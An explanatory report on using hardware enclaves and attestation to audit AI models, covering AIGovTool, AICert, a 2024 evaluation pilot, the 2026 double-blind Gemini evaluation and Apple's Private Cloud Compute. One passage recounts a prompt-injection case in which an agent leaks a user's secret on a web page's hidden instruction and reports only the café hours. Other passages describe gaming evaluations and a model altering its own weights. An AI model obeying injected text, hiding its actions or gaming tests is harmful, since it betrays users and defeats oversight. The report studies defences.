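Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for an ordinary four-core CPU ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of this cost came from using CPUs. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the price because the team had to rent an eight-core server to give the enclave four cores. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to have perhaps a fivefold overhead, though they did not build one. The H100 studies above suggest that the overhead could be much lower, since throughput fell by less than 20% when a single model stayed loaded.

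The scores suggest that the enclave did not change the model's behaviour. The gap in accuracy between the enclave run and either CPU run without an enclave was smaller than the roughly four percentage points that chance alone can produce with 500 questions and accuracy near 50%. The GPU run was more accurate because it used 16-bit weights and a different context size.

The scoring rule made a larger difference. Some of the model's MMLU answers were not in the required format, and leaving them out raised the accuracy measured in the enclave from 51.4% to 57.4%. A developer and a regulator who agreed on the model and the questions could therefore still disagree about the score, unless the approved script also specified how to count badly formatted answers.

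### A sample certificate

A certificate for an audit on a confidential GPU could combine the fields from these designs. The values below are invented.

| Line | Example | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Genuine Intel TDX processor, current firmware, debugging off | Intel, through the chip's certificate |
| GPU | Genuine H100, firmware and driver match the reference values | Nvidia |
| Server software | Image hash 4be1… | The CPU vouches for the hash. Whoever reviewed and rebuilt the source vouches for what the software does |
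| Model | Hash a93f…, covering weights, tokenizer and configuration | The server software vouches for the hash. The developer vouches that it belongs to the named model |
| Policy | Hash 07d2…, covering evaluation script, system prompt, settings and output rule | The server software vouches for the hash. The developer and the inspecting party both signed the policy |
| Test questions | Hash e51c…, 500 questions | The server software vouches for the hash. The inspecting party vouches for the contents |
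| Result | 12 toxic answers out of 500 | The server software |
| Nonce | 83f0… | The inspecting party, which chose it |
| Session key | Hash c6a8… | The server software, which created the key inside the enclave |

Intel and Nvidia vouch only for their chips. Every line about the audit depends on the server software, so a flaw in that software could make the reported model, policy and result wrong while all the signatures remained valid.

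The model line includes the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads, because changing it would change the answers. A developer can connect a hash to a product name with OpenSSF Model Signing, an open format that Nvidia uses for its own models. The publisher signs a list of hashes for every file in the model, including the tokenizer and configuration, and needs no special chip to do so. Without this signature, the certificate would show that some model passed the test, but not that it was the model the company sells.

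Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This would make a false result easier to detect, but it would also put the weights and the test questions at more risk, because breaking any one of the enclaves would reveal them.

### When the model changes

A hash identifies a model's file but doesn't show what the model can do. Quantizing the model or fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples) changes the hash, so a certificate for the original no longer applies, even if the model behaves almost identically. The hash also doesn't show how much changed. Correcting one weight and training away the model's refusal to help with weapons would both produce a completely different hash.

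One solution is to run each change inside an enclave and sign a record of it. The preparation stage of Attestable Audits does this for quantization. PAL\*M extends the idea to dataset processing, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions. For a fine-tune, the signed evidence contains hashes of the original model, the new model, the tokenizer, the training settings and the data. An inspector can link these records: the first shows that model B came from model A and dataset D, the next that B received a certain score, and the last that B produced a certain answer.

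Training data needs a special hash because it is often too large for protected memory. The program reads records in random order from a disk that the chip owner controls, and an ordinary running hash would change with the order. PAL\*M hashes each record together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results:

dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod q

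Here h is a hash function and q is a 2,048-bit prime number. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so random sampling does not affect the hash. If the chip owner alters or replaces a record, the product changes.

Measurement and attestation added at most 2.3% overhead to fine-tuning, 4.8% to quantization and 11.2% to an MMLU evaluation. The team checked the protocol with an automated prover, assuming that the chips work as specified and that nobody attacks them physically.

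These records show where a model came from but don't establish that it is still safe. Schnabl and colleagues propose that auditing the quantized model can replace auditing the original, and their comparison gives this some support. On MMLU answers in a readable format, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% and the 8-bit model 57.5%. Of 500 ToxicChat answers, 10 were toxic at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. But the comparison covered only one small model on three benchmarks, and a regulator worried about a rarer ability would have to test both versions for it.

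Fine-tuning is harder to handle. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, while controls in the surrounding platform can survive. A policy would therefore need to state which changes require a new audit. The chain also covers only changes made inside an attested enclave. A model fine-tuned elsewhere has a new hash and no record of its origin.

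### When the approved code has a flaw

Approval by hash ensures that the agreed code runs, including any mistakes in it. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the problem with invented data. A user told an agent a secret, asked it not to reveal it, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page the agent fetched contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours. The attested software had worked as designed. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but it recorded the outgoing message, so the user could find it afterwards.

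The usual remedy is for both sides to read the code, which is difficult if the developer wants to keep it secret. Imamura proposes auditing secret code inside an enclave. One enclave builds the program and signs a link between the source code's hash and the finished program's measurement. A second enclave runs security tests on the same source and signs the results. An inspecting party can match the two certificates without seeing the source. The prototype covers only part of this design, running a syntax check and a security scanner on Python code in an Intel SGX enclave without a GPU.

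Such a certificate shows only that a program passed particular tests. If a test used random inputs, the program could still have flaws that those inputs did not trigger. A developer could also run many audits and present only the favourable ones. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that the inspecting party specify in advance which tests it requires. The same applies to model evaluations, where a developer could otherwise try several scripts or versions of a model and publish the best score.

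### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard that combines a model's hash, a policy and key release. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the Weight Custody Manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence a machine must present. The model's builder and the custodian that runs the key service both sign the manifest.

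After a machine passes attestation and receives the key, its permission expires unless it renews on schedule. If a renewal fails, the software must stop serving the model and erase the key. A regulator could use the same mechanism to limit usage by refusing renewal. That would work only if the software had a reliable clock and erased the key. Siddique notes that the standard's reference code alone cannot prove that the key was erased.

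The public demonstration tested the decision rule without the protective hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The standard's 91 public tests also passed, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence.

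OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Builders who want to rely on the standard would still have to test it on the machines they plan to use. Even on real hardware, the broker would release the key to an attacker who had extracted a chip's signing key.

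## What did the first governance demonstrations of 2023 and 2024 show?

Most of the designs described above date from 2025 and 2026, but three smaller projects came first. AIGovTool let a model's owner limit how others used the model. AICert recorded how a model was trained. In the third project, a government institute and an AI company jointly approved an evaluation.

### AIGovTool: lending a model without giving up control

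The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a Paris start-up founded in 2021 to protect the data people send to AI models, released AIGovTool on 30 November 2023. It is designed for cases where an "AI custodian" owns a valuable model and an "AI borrower" wants to run it on the borrower's own machines. Normally the borrower could copy the weights. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries.

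The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, know how much the borrower uses the model, and be able to switch it off. To provide this, Mithril adapted BlindAI, its existing software for running models inside Intel SGX enclaves. The hardware was a third-generation Intel Xeon processor, with no GPU. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out the protocol, which runs roughly as follows:

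1. The custodian supplies the borrower with a server that contains the enclave software but no model, and sets the number of requests the user may make.
2. The enclave starts and sends its attestation report to the custodian's server. The custodian checks that the right code is running and that the hardware is isolating its memory. The two then agree on an encryption key.
3. The custodian sends the encrypted model, which only the enclave can decrypt.
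4. Before each run, the enclave asks the custodian's server whether the user has any requests left. If so, it runs the model and returns the answer.
5. When the requests run out, the enclave asks for more, and the custodian approves or refuses.

Step 4 gives the custodian an off-switch. If the custodian shuts down its server, the enclave gets no approval and refuses every request. A borrower who cut the connection to escape monitoring would also stop the model.

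The demonstration used COVIDNet, a neural network for detecting signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It showed both controls working as intended, first when a user reached the request limit and then when a user lost access after the custodian's server shut down.

The "compute budget" counted requests, not arithmetic operations. That is reasonable for an X-ray classifier, which does about the same work for each request. A language model may do thousands of times more work for a long report than for a one-word answer, so the number of requests would be a poor measure of its computation.

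Neither organisation reported an attempt to extract the weights. The Future of Life Institute said the prototype was not necessarily ready for use, because CPUs were too slow and "specific hardware attacks" still needed countermeasures. A borrower with physical possession of the processor could attempt such attacks, but the published instructions are for running the software on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft holds the processor.

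The French company Quarkslab had audited BlindAI's security. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) found one low-severity vulnerability, which could let someone crash the server by sending it too many models, and seven minor weaknesses. They found nothing critical or exploitable. One of the minor weaknesses was that the software always used zero as the nonce when it requested a signed report from the processor. The audit covered BlindAI's server but not its client program or the request limit and off-switch that AIGovTool added.

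Mithril planned a GPU version for the end of 2024, along with shared ownership of a model and a switch to slow it down, but the public code did not reach that stage. As of April 2025, the last change to the repository, Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023), was from the day of the announcement.

### AICert: a signed record of fine-tuning

The second project grew out of a 2023 stunt in which Mithril altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to spread misinformation and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. Millet's *AICert v1.0* presents the new tool as a response to users' lack of a reliable way to check where a model came from.

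Outsiders usually can't confirm how a model was trained by repeating the training, even if the developer publishes its data and training code. Training is expensive, and two runs with identical code and data can produce different weights. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) therefore proposes recording the training as it happens. Its prototype, AICert, creates an "AI bill of materials", a signed document that links a model's weights to the code, data and computation that produced them.

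AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the separate security chip mentioned earlier, which keeps its running hashes in registers and signs them on request. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* and the tool's public repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), show what each register holds:

| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The machine's firmware |
| 4 | The operating system's kernel and start-up files |
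| 12 and 13 | Extra kernel settings and system extensions, which must be absent |
| 15 | The certificate of the server that runs the training |
| 14 | The inputs: the base model and the other files named in the training configuration |
| 8 | The outputs: the new weights |

AICert starts a virtual machine on Azure from a fixed image. It downloads and hashes the exact versions of the model and dataset that the developer specified. The fine-tuning then runs in a container with no outside connection, so the program can't bring in more data. When training ends, AICert hashes the new weights and has the TPM sign all the registers. The sample configuration fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples of instructions and answers.

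Anyone who receives the bill of materials can run a command to check the signature and the software measurements, but they have to compare the hashes of the training inputs by hand. Some of those hashes use SHA-1. Researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash since 2017, so a dishonest developer might be able to prepare a harmless file to show the inspector and a harmful one to train on.

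#### Who signed it

AICert relied on trust in the cloud provider, although Aguirre and Millet write that modern hardware allows this kind of certification "without relying on a trusted third party". Cloud customers do not get a physical TPM, so Microsoft supplied a virtual one, which is software that imitates the chip. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* lists the cloud provider as a trusted party. A dishonest provider could have certified training that never took place.

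Even the link to Microsoft may have been incomplete. Mithril used Azure's virtual TPMs in a sister project, BlindLlama. Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, part of the BlindLlama documentation, warns that Azure did not yet provide a signed endorsement for the key that signs the measurements. Without that endorsement, users have no certificate chain showing that the key belongs to a genuine Azure TPM.

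The GPU in AICert's default machine signed nothing. It was an A100, from the Nvidia generation before Hopper, and had no confidential mode. AICert also did not protect the training data, and it worked only with data that was already public.

#### What the record covers

AICert covered only fine-tuning. The record identifies the starting version of TinyLlama but contains no evidence of how that version was trained. A regulator could not use it to determine whether a developer had trained a large model from scratch.

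The record also includes a figure for the amount of computation, which comes from the training program itself. Mithril considers this more accurate than the alternative, which is to calculate an upper limit:

computation ≤ number of GPUs × peak operations per second × training time in seconds

The training program's figure is probably more useful to an ordinary user, but an upper limit has an advantage for an inspector because counting errors in the training program can't make the limit too low. One A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. At that rate, it would take about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a test on this scale provides little evidence about the training runs that regulators most want to check.

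Aguirre and Millet claim that a verifier could use the record to confirm that fine-tuning involved no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. A hash cannot show either, so the verifier would still have to obtain and examine the data and code. They concede that the project had not yet addressed how to detect poisoned models and datasets, that no third party had audited AICert, and that its robustness was untested.

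#### What became of AICert

Mithril planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs next. In *Mithril Security Summer Update*, Millet also promised protection for training data within twelve months. By then the company was already moving away from this work. According to Sifted's *H Company quietly acquires open-source AI agents startup* (2025), Mithril's founder had announced in early 2024 that the company would put its resources into software for AI agents that use the web. H Company, a larger French start-up, bought Mithril in the second half of that year.

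As of May 2025, the last change to AICert's public code was on 25 June 2024, four weeks before the Future of Life Institute published its article. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* still lists links to benchmark results and support for Amazon's and Google's clouds as "coming soon", and warns against using the tool in production. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeated that warning as of August 2025.

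Other researchers have continued the idea. PAL\*M, described above, records fine-tuning on an Intel TDX machine with an H100, which is close to what Mithril had planned. *AIBoMGen* (2026) also proposes a bill of materials for training, because the model cards developers write by hand are only their own claims.

### The 2024 pilot: two organisations and an H100

The third demonstration was the first of the three to use a GPU enclave and to involve two organisations that might really want to keep secrets from each other. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data, ran it with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, it was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations.

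The pilot was a rehearsal for an evaluation in which both the test questions and the model weights had to stay secret. It used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of AISI's confidential data.

Each organisation ran a server, called a Datasite, that held its asset. The enclave was a confidential container on Azure, running on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an H100 GPU. PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, ran on both Datasites and the enclave and managed the requests and approvals. Both sides also had to approve the network connections between them.

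The evaluation went through four stages:

1. Each side published a mock version of its asset, with the same format as the real one but invented contents. A researcher from either organisation could use the mocks to write and try out the evaluation code.
2. The researcher submitted the code with a set of policies on what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run.
3. AISI and Anthropic reviewed the code and policies separately. Each could also check the enclave's attestation. Both then signed their approval.
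4. The two Datasites sent the real assets to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the approved code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

Neither side needed to see the other's asset, but both could read all of the code. Anthropic could therefore see how AISI's test worked, but not the questions in it. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined was working on a way to hide the architecture.

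#### The timing

Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The human steps took the other 27 minutes or so, 96% of the total. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation once the assets were in the enclave.

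Trask and colleagues treat the 28 minutes as a baseline for future work on how organisations can agree more quickly. Agreement would probably take longer in a real evaluation, which would have more code to review. The pilot's model and data were small and public, so no one had much to lose by approving too quickly. The team also planned to assess how long each organisation took to get internal permission for the pilot, but published no figure. The 71 seconds, which the team attributes mainly to immature software, can't be used to predict the speed of a large evaluation either.

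Participants found the process too technical. They asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without showing users the certificates behind it.

#### Joint approval, not attestation

Trask and colleagues write that the pilot is about how two organisations might jointly approve a computation on private assets, and "is not about the attestation process". They regarded enclaves as already well studied, but no one knew whether two organisations, each with its own idea of what had to stay secret, could agree on a computation and then enforce the agreement.

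The software checked the enclave automatically before each operation, and Microsoft's and Nvidia's attestation services verified the evidence. But the team did not publish the measurements or report trying to make the check fail, for example by changing the software or using a GPU outside confidential mode. The pilot therefore shows that attestation can be part of a working approval process, but provides no new evidence that it would catch a participant who cheated.

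The pilot couldn't show whether Anthropic would trust an enclave with its real weights, because both assets were public and a leak would have harmed neither side. In their 2026 paper on the Gemini evaluation, Trask and colleagues themselves say that the earlier pilot did not achieve the key objective of protecting two organisations' proprietary assets. Beers and Toner acknowledge that large models will need much more engineering, but they go too far in writing that the basic research problems are solved and that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers.

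Beers and Toner also point out that the model's owner could refuse any request. The software enforces an agreement once both sides have made one, but a regulator would need legal powers to make an unwilling company take part.

### Which parts each demonstration attested

None of the three attested the model, the chip and the policy together.

| | Model | Chip | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGovTool | No. The custodian supplied the model and already knew what it was | Intel CPU, through SGX | Yes. The enclave's measured code enforced the request limit and off-switch |
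| AICert | Yes. The record held hashes of the base model and the new weights | No. Microsoft's virtual TPM vouched for the machine's software, and the GPU signed nothing | In part. The record identified the training code and settings, but no one had agreed on rules for them |
| 2024 pilot | No. The published account describes no hash of the weights | AMD CPU and Nvidia H100 | Yes. PySyft, running inside the attested enclave, ran only code that both sides had approved |

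The missing model evidence would matter a great deal in a real version of the 2024 pilot. AISI could confirm that the approved test ran on a genuine H100, but would have to take Anthropic's word that the tested weights were those of the model the public uses. AIGovTool did not have this problem, because the party checking the attestation had also supplied the weights.

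## What did the 2026 double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model establish?

On 27 August 2026, five organisations announced two pilot double-blind evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The organisations were Google DeepMind, OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. Both pilots used a GPU enclave to protect real secrets on both sides. The evaluators were not supposed to see the model's weights, and Google was not supposed to see the test prompts. The prompts were less well protected than the weights, because Google also ran the cloud and helped to check the enclave.

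### Why both sides wanted secrecy

An outside evaluator usually tests a proprietary model by sending prompts as readable text to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep the prompts, but the evaluator can't check this, and they may still end up in later training data by accident. A model that has trained on the test questions tends to score higher than it should, which is called benchmark contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. Trask and colleagues' technical account of the pilots cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested.

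The evaluator could protect the prompts by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form for this purpose.

Secret prompts block only one way of inflating a score. The paper also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one leading lab had tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the top scorer. A developer that learned its scores could do the same in a double-blind evaluation without seeing the prompts. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the number of runs and record a hash of each model entered.

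### The two pilots

AVERI ran its evaluation first, and the Singapore institute followed, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

For AVERI's evaluation, Gemini ran in a confidential virtual machine on a Google Cloud server with Intel TDX and one H100. The operating system came from Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for running containers in confidential virtual machines. Google's Model Server ran the model and exchanged data with the other programs through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on one machine without using the network. PySyft handled the submissions and approvals, as it had in 2024.

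The prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. These covered hazards including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and few people had seen them, even in the working groups that defined the hazards.

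AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff evaluate them. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the answers either, which matters because an answer often reveals the question. This differs from the general design, in which the enclave scores the answers and releases only overall figures. The enclave's attestation therefore can't be used to verify the grades, and a regulator who wanted to rely on them would also have to trust AVERI's staff. The grades also may not be comparable with published AILuminate results, which MLCommons produces with a set of specially tuned evaluation models.

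The Singapore institute used its own unpublished prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues describe the machine and the prompts in detail only for AVERI's evaluation.

### Approving code that the other side can't read

An enclave by itself protects one customer from a cloud company, but two users who want protection from each other also need to agree on what the enclave will run. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the classic "Millionaires' Problem", in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They start an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check the enclave's attestation before sending their balances.

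This works because the program itself contains no secrets. In a model evaluation, however, the developer may want to hide parts of its inference code (the program that runs the model), and the evaluator parts of its testing method. Neither can safely approve code it can't read, since the hidden lines might copy its data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on complicated code being built from calls to simpler functions. A company may need to hide how it combines additions and matrix multiplications, but not the operations themselves. The developer writes its inference code with an open-source library such as PyTorch or JAX and redacts the secret parts. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the redacted lines call only functions on an allow-list. The list could include PyTorch's function for adding two arrays of numbers, but not a function that opens a network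 connection.

If no function on the allow-list can send data out, no combination of those functions can either. The evaluator can therefore approve the hidden lines without learning how the developer combined the functions. The evaluator may redact its own code in the same way, but its allow-list must also exclude functions that could reveal the developer's secrets.

The method does not rule out leaks through output that the code is supposed to produce. Hidden code could disguise a prompt as part of an ordinary result, and a developer who received that result could recover the prompt. Google could not recover prompts this way because the answers went only to AVERI. An evaluator's hidden code could likewise try to pack information about the weights into the results the evaluator receives.

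An allow-list also provides little evidence that the test is fair. Using only harmless arithmetic, a developer could build a filter that replaces dangerous answers with refusals and switch it on just for the evaluation. The prompts would stay secret, but the evaluator would not be testing the public product. Trask and colleagues write that the two sides can be confident of both privacy and veracity, but for veracity the evaluator would also need evidence that the public product uses the same weights and code as the model tested.

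### The seven steps

The full protocol combines the allow-list with mutual approval:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The enclave contains suitable firmware, drivers, an operating system and PySyft. Whoever starts it can also switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
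3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark to develop against. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its private assets and its code, with redactions if it wants them.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts call only allow-listed functions. It reviews the code and tells the enclave whether it approves.
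7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed when submitting it.

Step 3 has to come before step 5 because attestation is useful only if each side checks it before sending its secrets. The main change from the 2024 pilot, in which each side could read all of the other's code, is in step 6.

Much depends on the reviewers in step 6. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes a flaw in PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier, which ran approved code without properly isolating it from the server. The Gemini pilot used the later 0.10 series.

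### Where the pilot departed from the design

Trask and colleagues describe an ideal in which anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from public source code, apart from the chipmakers' firmware, and each participant checks the attestation without relying on a central service. They list three ways in which the pilot fell short.

First, AVERI could neither inspect all of the model's code nor restrict all of it to an allow-list, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite uses some proprietary Google components. The team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. It told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

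This weakens the new part of the design. The allow-list was meant to show that hidden model code could not send the prompts anywhere, but it did not cover all of that code. Attestation could still confirm that a particular file was running, but not what the file did with the prompts. The paper says that enclave software in general should have outbound messaging removed or restricted, but it does not say how the pilot restricted Google's proprietary code. A firm block on outgoing connections would have addressed much of this problem.

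The operating system was a smaller problem. Google publishes the system's source code and reference values, and outsiders have validated the build process. But the build uses private signing keys, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical file. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave runs the version Google published but can't independently confirm that this version was built from the public source. Google could narrow this gap by publishing the unsigned files, if outsiders could rebuild them and compare the results.

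Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this "increases the trust placed in it". They plan to revisit all three points in future work.

### Google's three roles

AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from Google, but Google owned the model, operated the cloud and was part of the process that checked the enclave. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google for assurance that Google could not read the prompts. In the usual commercial case, the party that the customer distrusts does not hold all of these roles.

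It is reasonable to assume that the cloud provider and the chipmaker will not collude when each has a reputation to protect and neither can cheat alone. But if an evaluator relies on the cloud provider's verdict, the provider may be able to cheat without the chipmaker's help. It could approve a machine that has its protections turned off or runs altered software, and the evaluator would still see a valid signature. The pilot's software included Nvidia's attestation tools, which can check the GPU, but the paper does not say whether AVERI independently checked the signatures from Intel and Nvidia.

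The departures from the design also make one another worse. An evaluator who can't read a program can rely on its hash instead, and one who can't rebuild a program can rely on the published reference value. But in the pilot, Google both published the reference value for the operating system and verified the report.

| What AVERI needed to know | Basis in the ideal design | Basis in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
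| The model's code can't send the prompts out | Both sides read the code, and an allow-list restricts the hidden parts | AVERI accepted some proprietary code without either check |
| The operating system matches its public source | Anyone can rebuild it | Google's reference values and an outside validation of the build process |
| The enclave is genuine and runs the approved software | Each participant verifies the report | Google's services signed and verified the report |
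| The weights are those of the public Gemini model | The protocol includes no such check | Google supplied the weights |

The last row concerns a separate problem. Trask and colleagues describe a signed hash of the enclave's software, but no hash of the weights that AVERI could compare with those of the model Google sells. In the terms used earlier, the pilot attested the chip and part of the policy, but not the model. AVERI could have made a rough check by sending some of AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and Google's ordinary service. Large differences between the answers would have been a warning sign, though similar answers would not have proved the weights identical.

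How much the three roles matter depends on what the evaluator fears. The announcement presents the pilots mainly as a remedy for contamination, and accidental contamination does not involve forged attestations. If Google's staff did not intend to read the prompts, an enclave on Google's own cloud would still keep the prompts out of the usual logs and training pipelines. The remaining accidental risk is that the unread code records the prompts, since software that serves models often logs requests for debugging. Blocking all outgoing data except AVERI's results would again deal with this risk.

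A regulator investigating Google would have more reason to worry about deliberate deception. To cheat, Google would have to subvert a security service that it also sells to other customers, which would harm the company if anyone found out. There is no sign in the paper or the announcements that this happened. But the set-up gives little protection to an inspecting party that does not already trust Google.

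The simplest improvement would be for evaluators to verify the chipmakers' signatures on their own computers. Running the enclave in another company's cloud would separate the roles more fully, but Google would have to let its weights leave its infrastructure. Trask and colleagues say model owners want to keep their weights on their own infrastructure, and they list avoiding a transfer to the evaluator's machines as an advantage of their method.

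### What the published accounts leave out

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the pilots' "methodology and findings", but the paper contains no findings about the model. It doesn't give scores, a breakdown by hazard or the number of prompts, and neither do the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined. An outsider therefore can't tell from these accounts how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was, or whether keeping the prompts secret changed the result. Comparing the model's performance on AILuminate's public practice prompts and on equally difficult reserve prompts could have tested the effect of secrecy, because much better performance on the public prompts would have suggested contamination.

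The paper also contains no measurements of speed. Its overhead figure, discussed earlier, did not come from a test of Gemini. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from the 2024 pilot, and they don't report how long these steps took in 2026. Those times would have been useful because Google's lawyers and security staff had real assets to protect this time.

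The paper also doesn't describe any attempt to break the set-up. For example, the team could have started the enclave with an altered program and checked that AVERI's software refused to send the prompts. It could also have added a line to the redacted code that tried to open a network connection, to see whether syft-restrict caught it. Without such tests, the pilots show that the protocol works when everyone follows it, but not how well it detects someone who doesn't.

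Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave could also be useful in evaluations of very capable models. They write that if a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt immediately. Ordinary attestation does not do this, because it measures software only as it loads. It would take a component that keeps measuring the software while it runs and can halt the machine, which the paper does not describe.

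People from all five organisations wrote the paper. Half of the 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. The authors state the pilot's main weaknesses, but nobody outside the project contributed to the paper.

### Real secrets on both sides

Unlike the 2024 pilot, in which both assets were public, the 2026 evaluation used confidential assets from both sides. Google loaded the unreleased weights of a commercial model, and the evaluators loaded prompts whose value depended on nobody at an AI company having seen them. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time an enclave protected one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark from each other. The closest precedent they mention is MedPerf, MLCommons' platform for medical AI, which had evaluated encrypted medical imaging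 models in Google's Confidential Space.

The pilots provided evidence about organisations' willingness to take part, as well as about the technology. It had been unclear whether a leading AI company would let an outside group's hidden prompts and approved code run next to its weights. According to OpenMined, Google agreed after its security, legal and engineering staff had examined the system. AVERI, MLCommons and a government institute agreed to entrust unpublished prompts to a machine in Google's cloud, even though they were testing Google's model. Other developers and evaluators can now cite these agreements as a precedent.

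Google risked less than the phrase "frontier class" suggests. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* dates a preview of the model to June 2025, more than a year before the announcement, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that the company had a successor by March 2026. The weights also stayed in Google's own cloud, so Google did not have to trust another operator with them. Loading the weights of its most capable model would be a harder decision for Google, and that model would probably also need the clusters of many enclaves that Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

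The evaluators arguably took the greater risk. Reserve prompts are useful because no model has processed them, so a leak would permanently destroy their value. A leak might also go unnoticed, since the only sign could be a later Gemini model doing suspiciously well on those prompts.

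## What does Apple's public log for Private Cloud Compute add?

A matching hash gives little assurance if the operator also decides which hashes are approved. The operator could serve most users with software that keeps prompts private, serve one journalist with a version that copies prompts, and publish a valid reference hash for each. A match also gives little assurance if only the operator can examine the software that the hash identifies.

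Apple addressed both problems with a public log. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, handles Apple Intelligence requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. Apple built it to protect privacy and promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, can see a request. The service originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips.

### How a request reaches a server

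Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the design, which works roughly as follows:

1. Apple builds a software image for its servers and enters the image's measurement in a transparency log. It publishes the image itself within 90 days, or sooner in some cases.
2. When a server starts, the security processor in Apple's chip loads a list of approved code that Apple has signed. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running, so the attestation covers all the code that can run.
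3. The user's device asks for a server, and a load balancer (a program that spreads requests across servers) offers a small group. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the measurement in the log.
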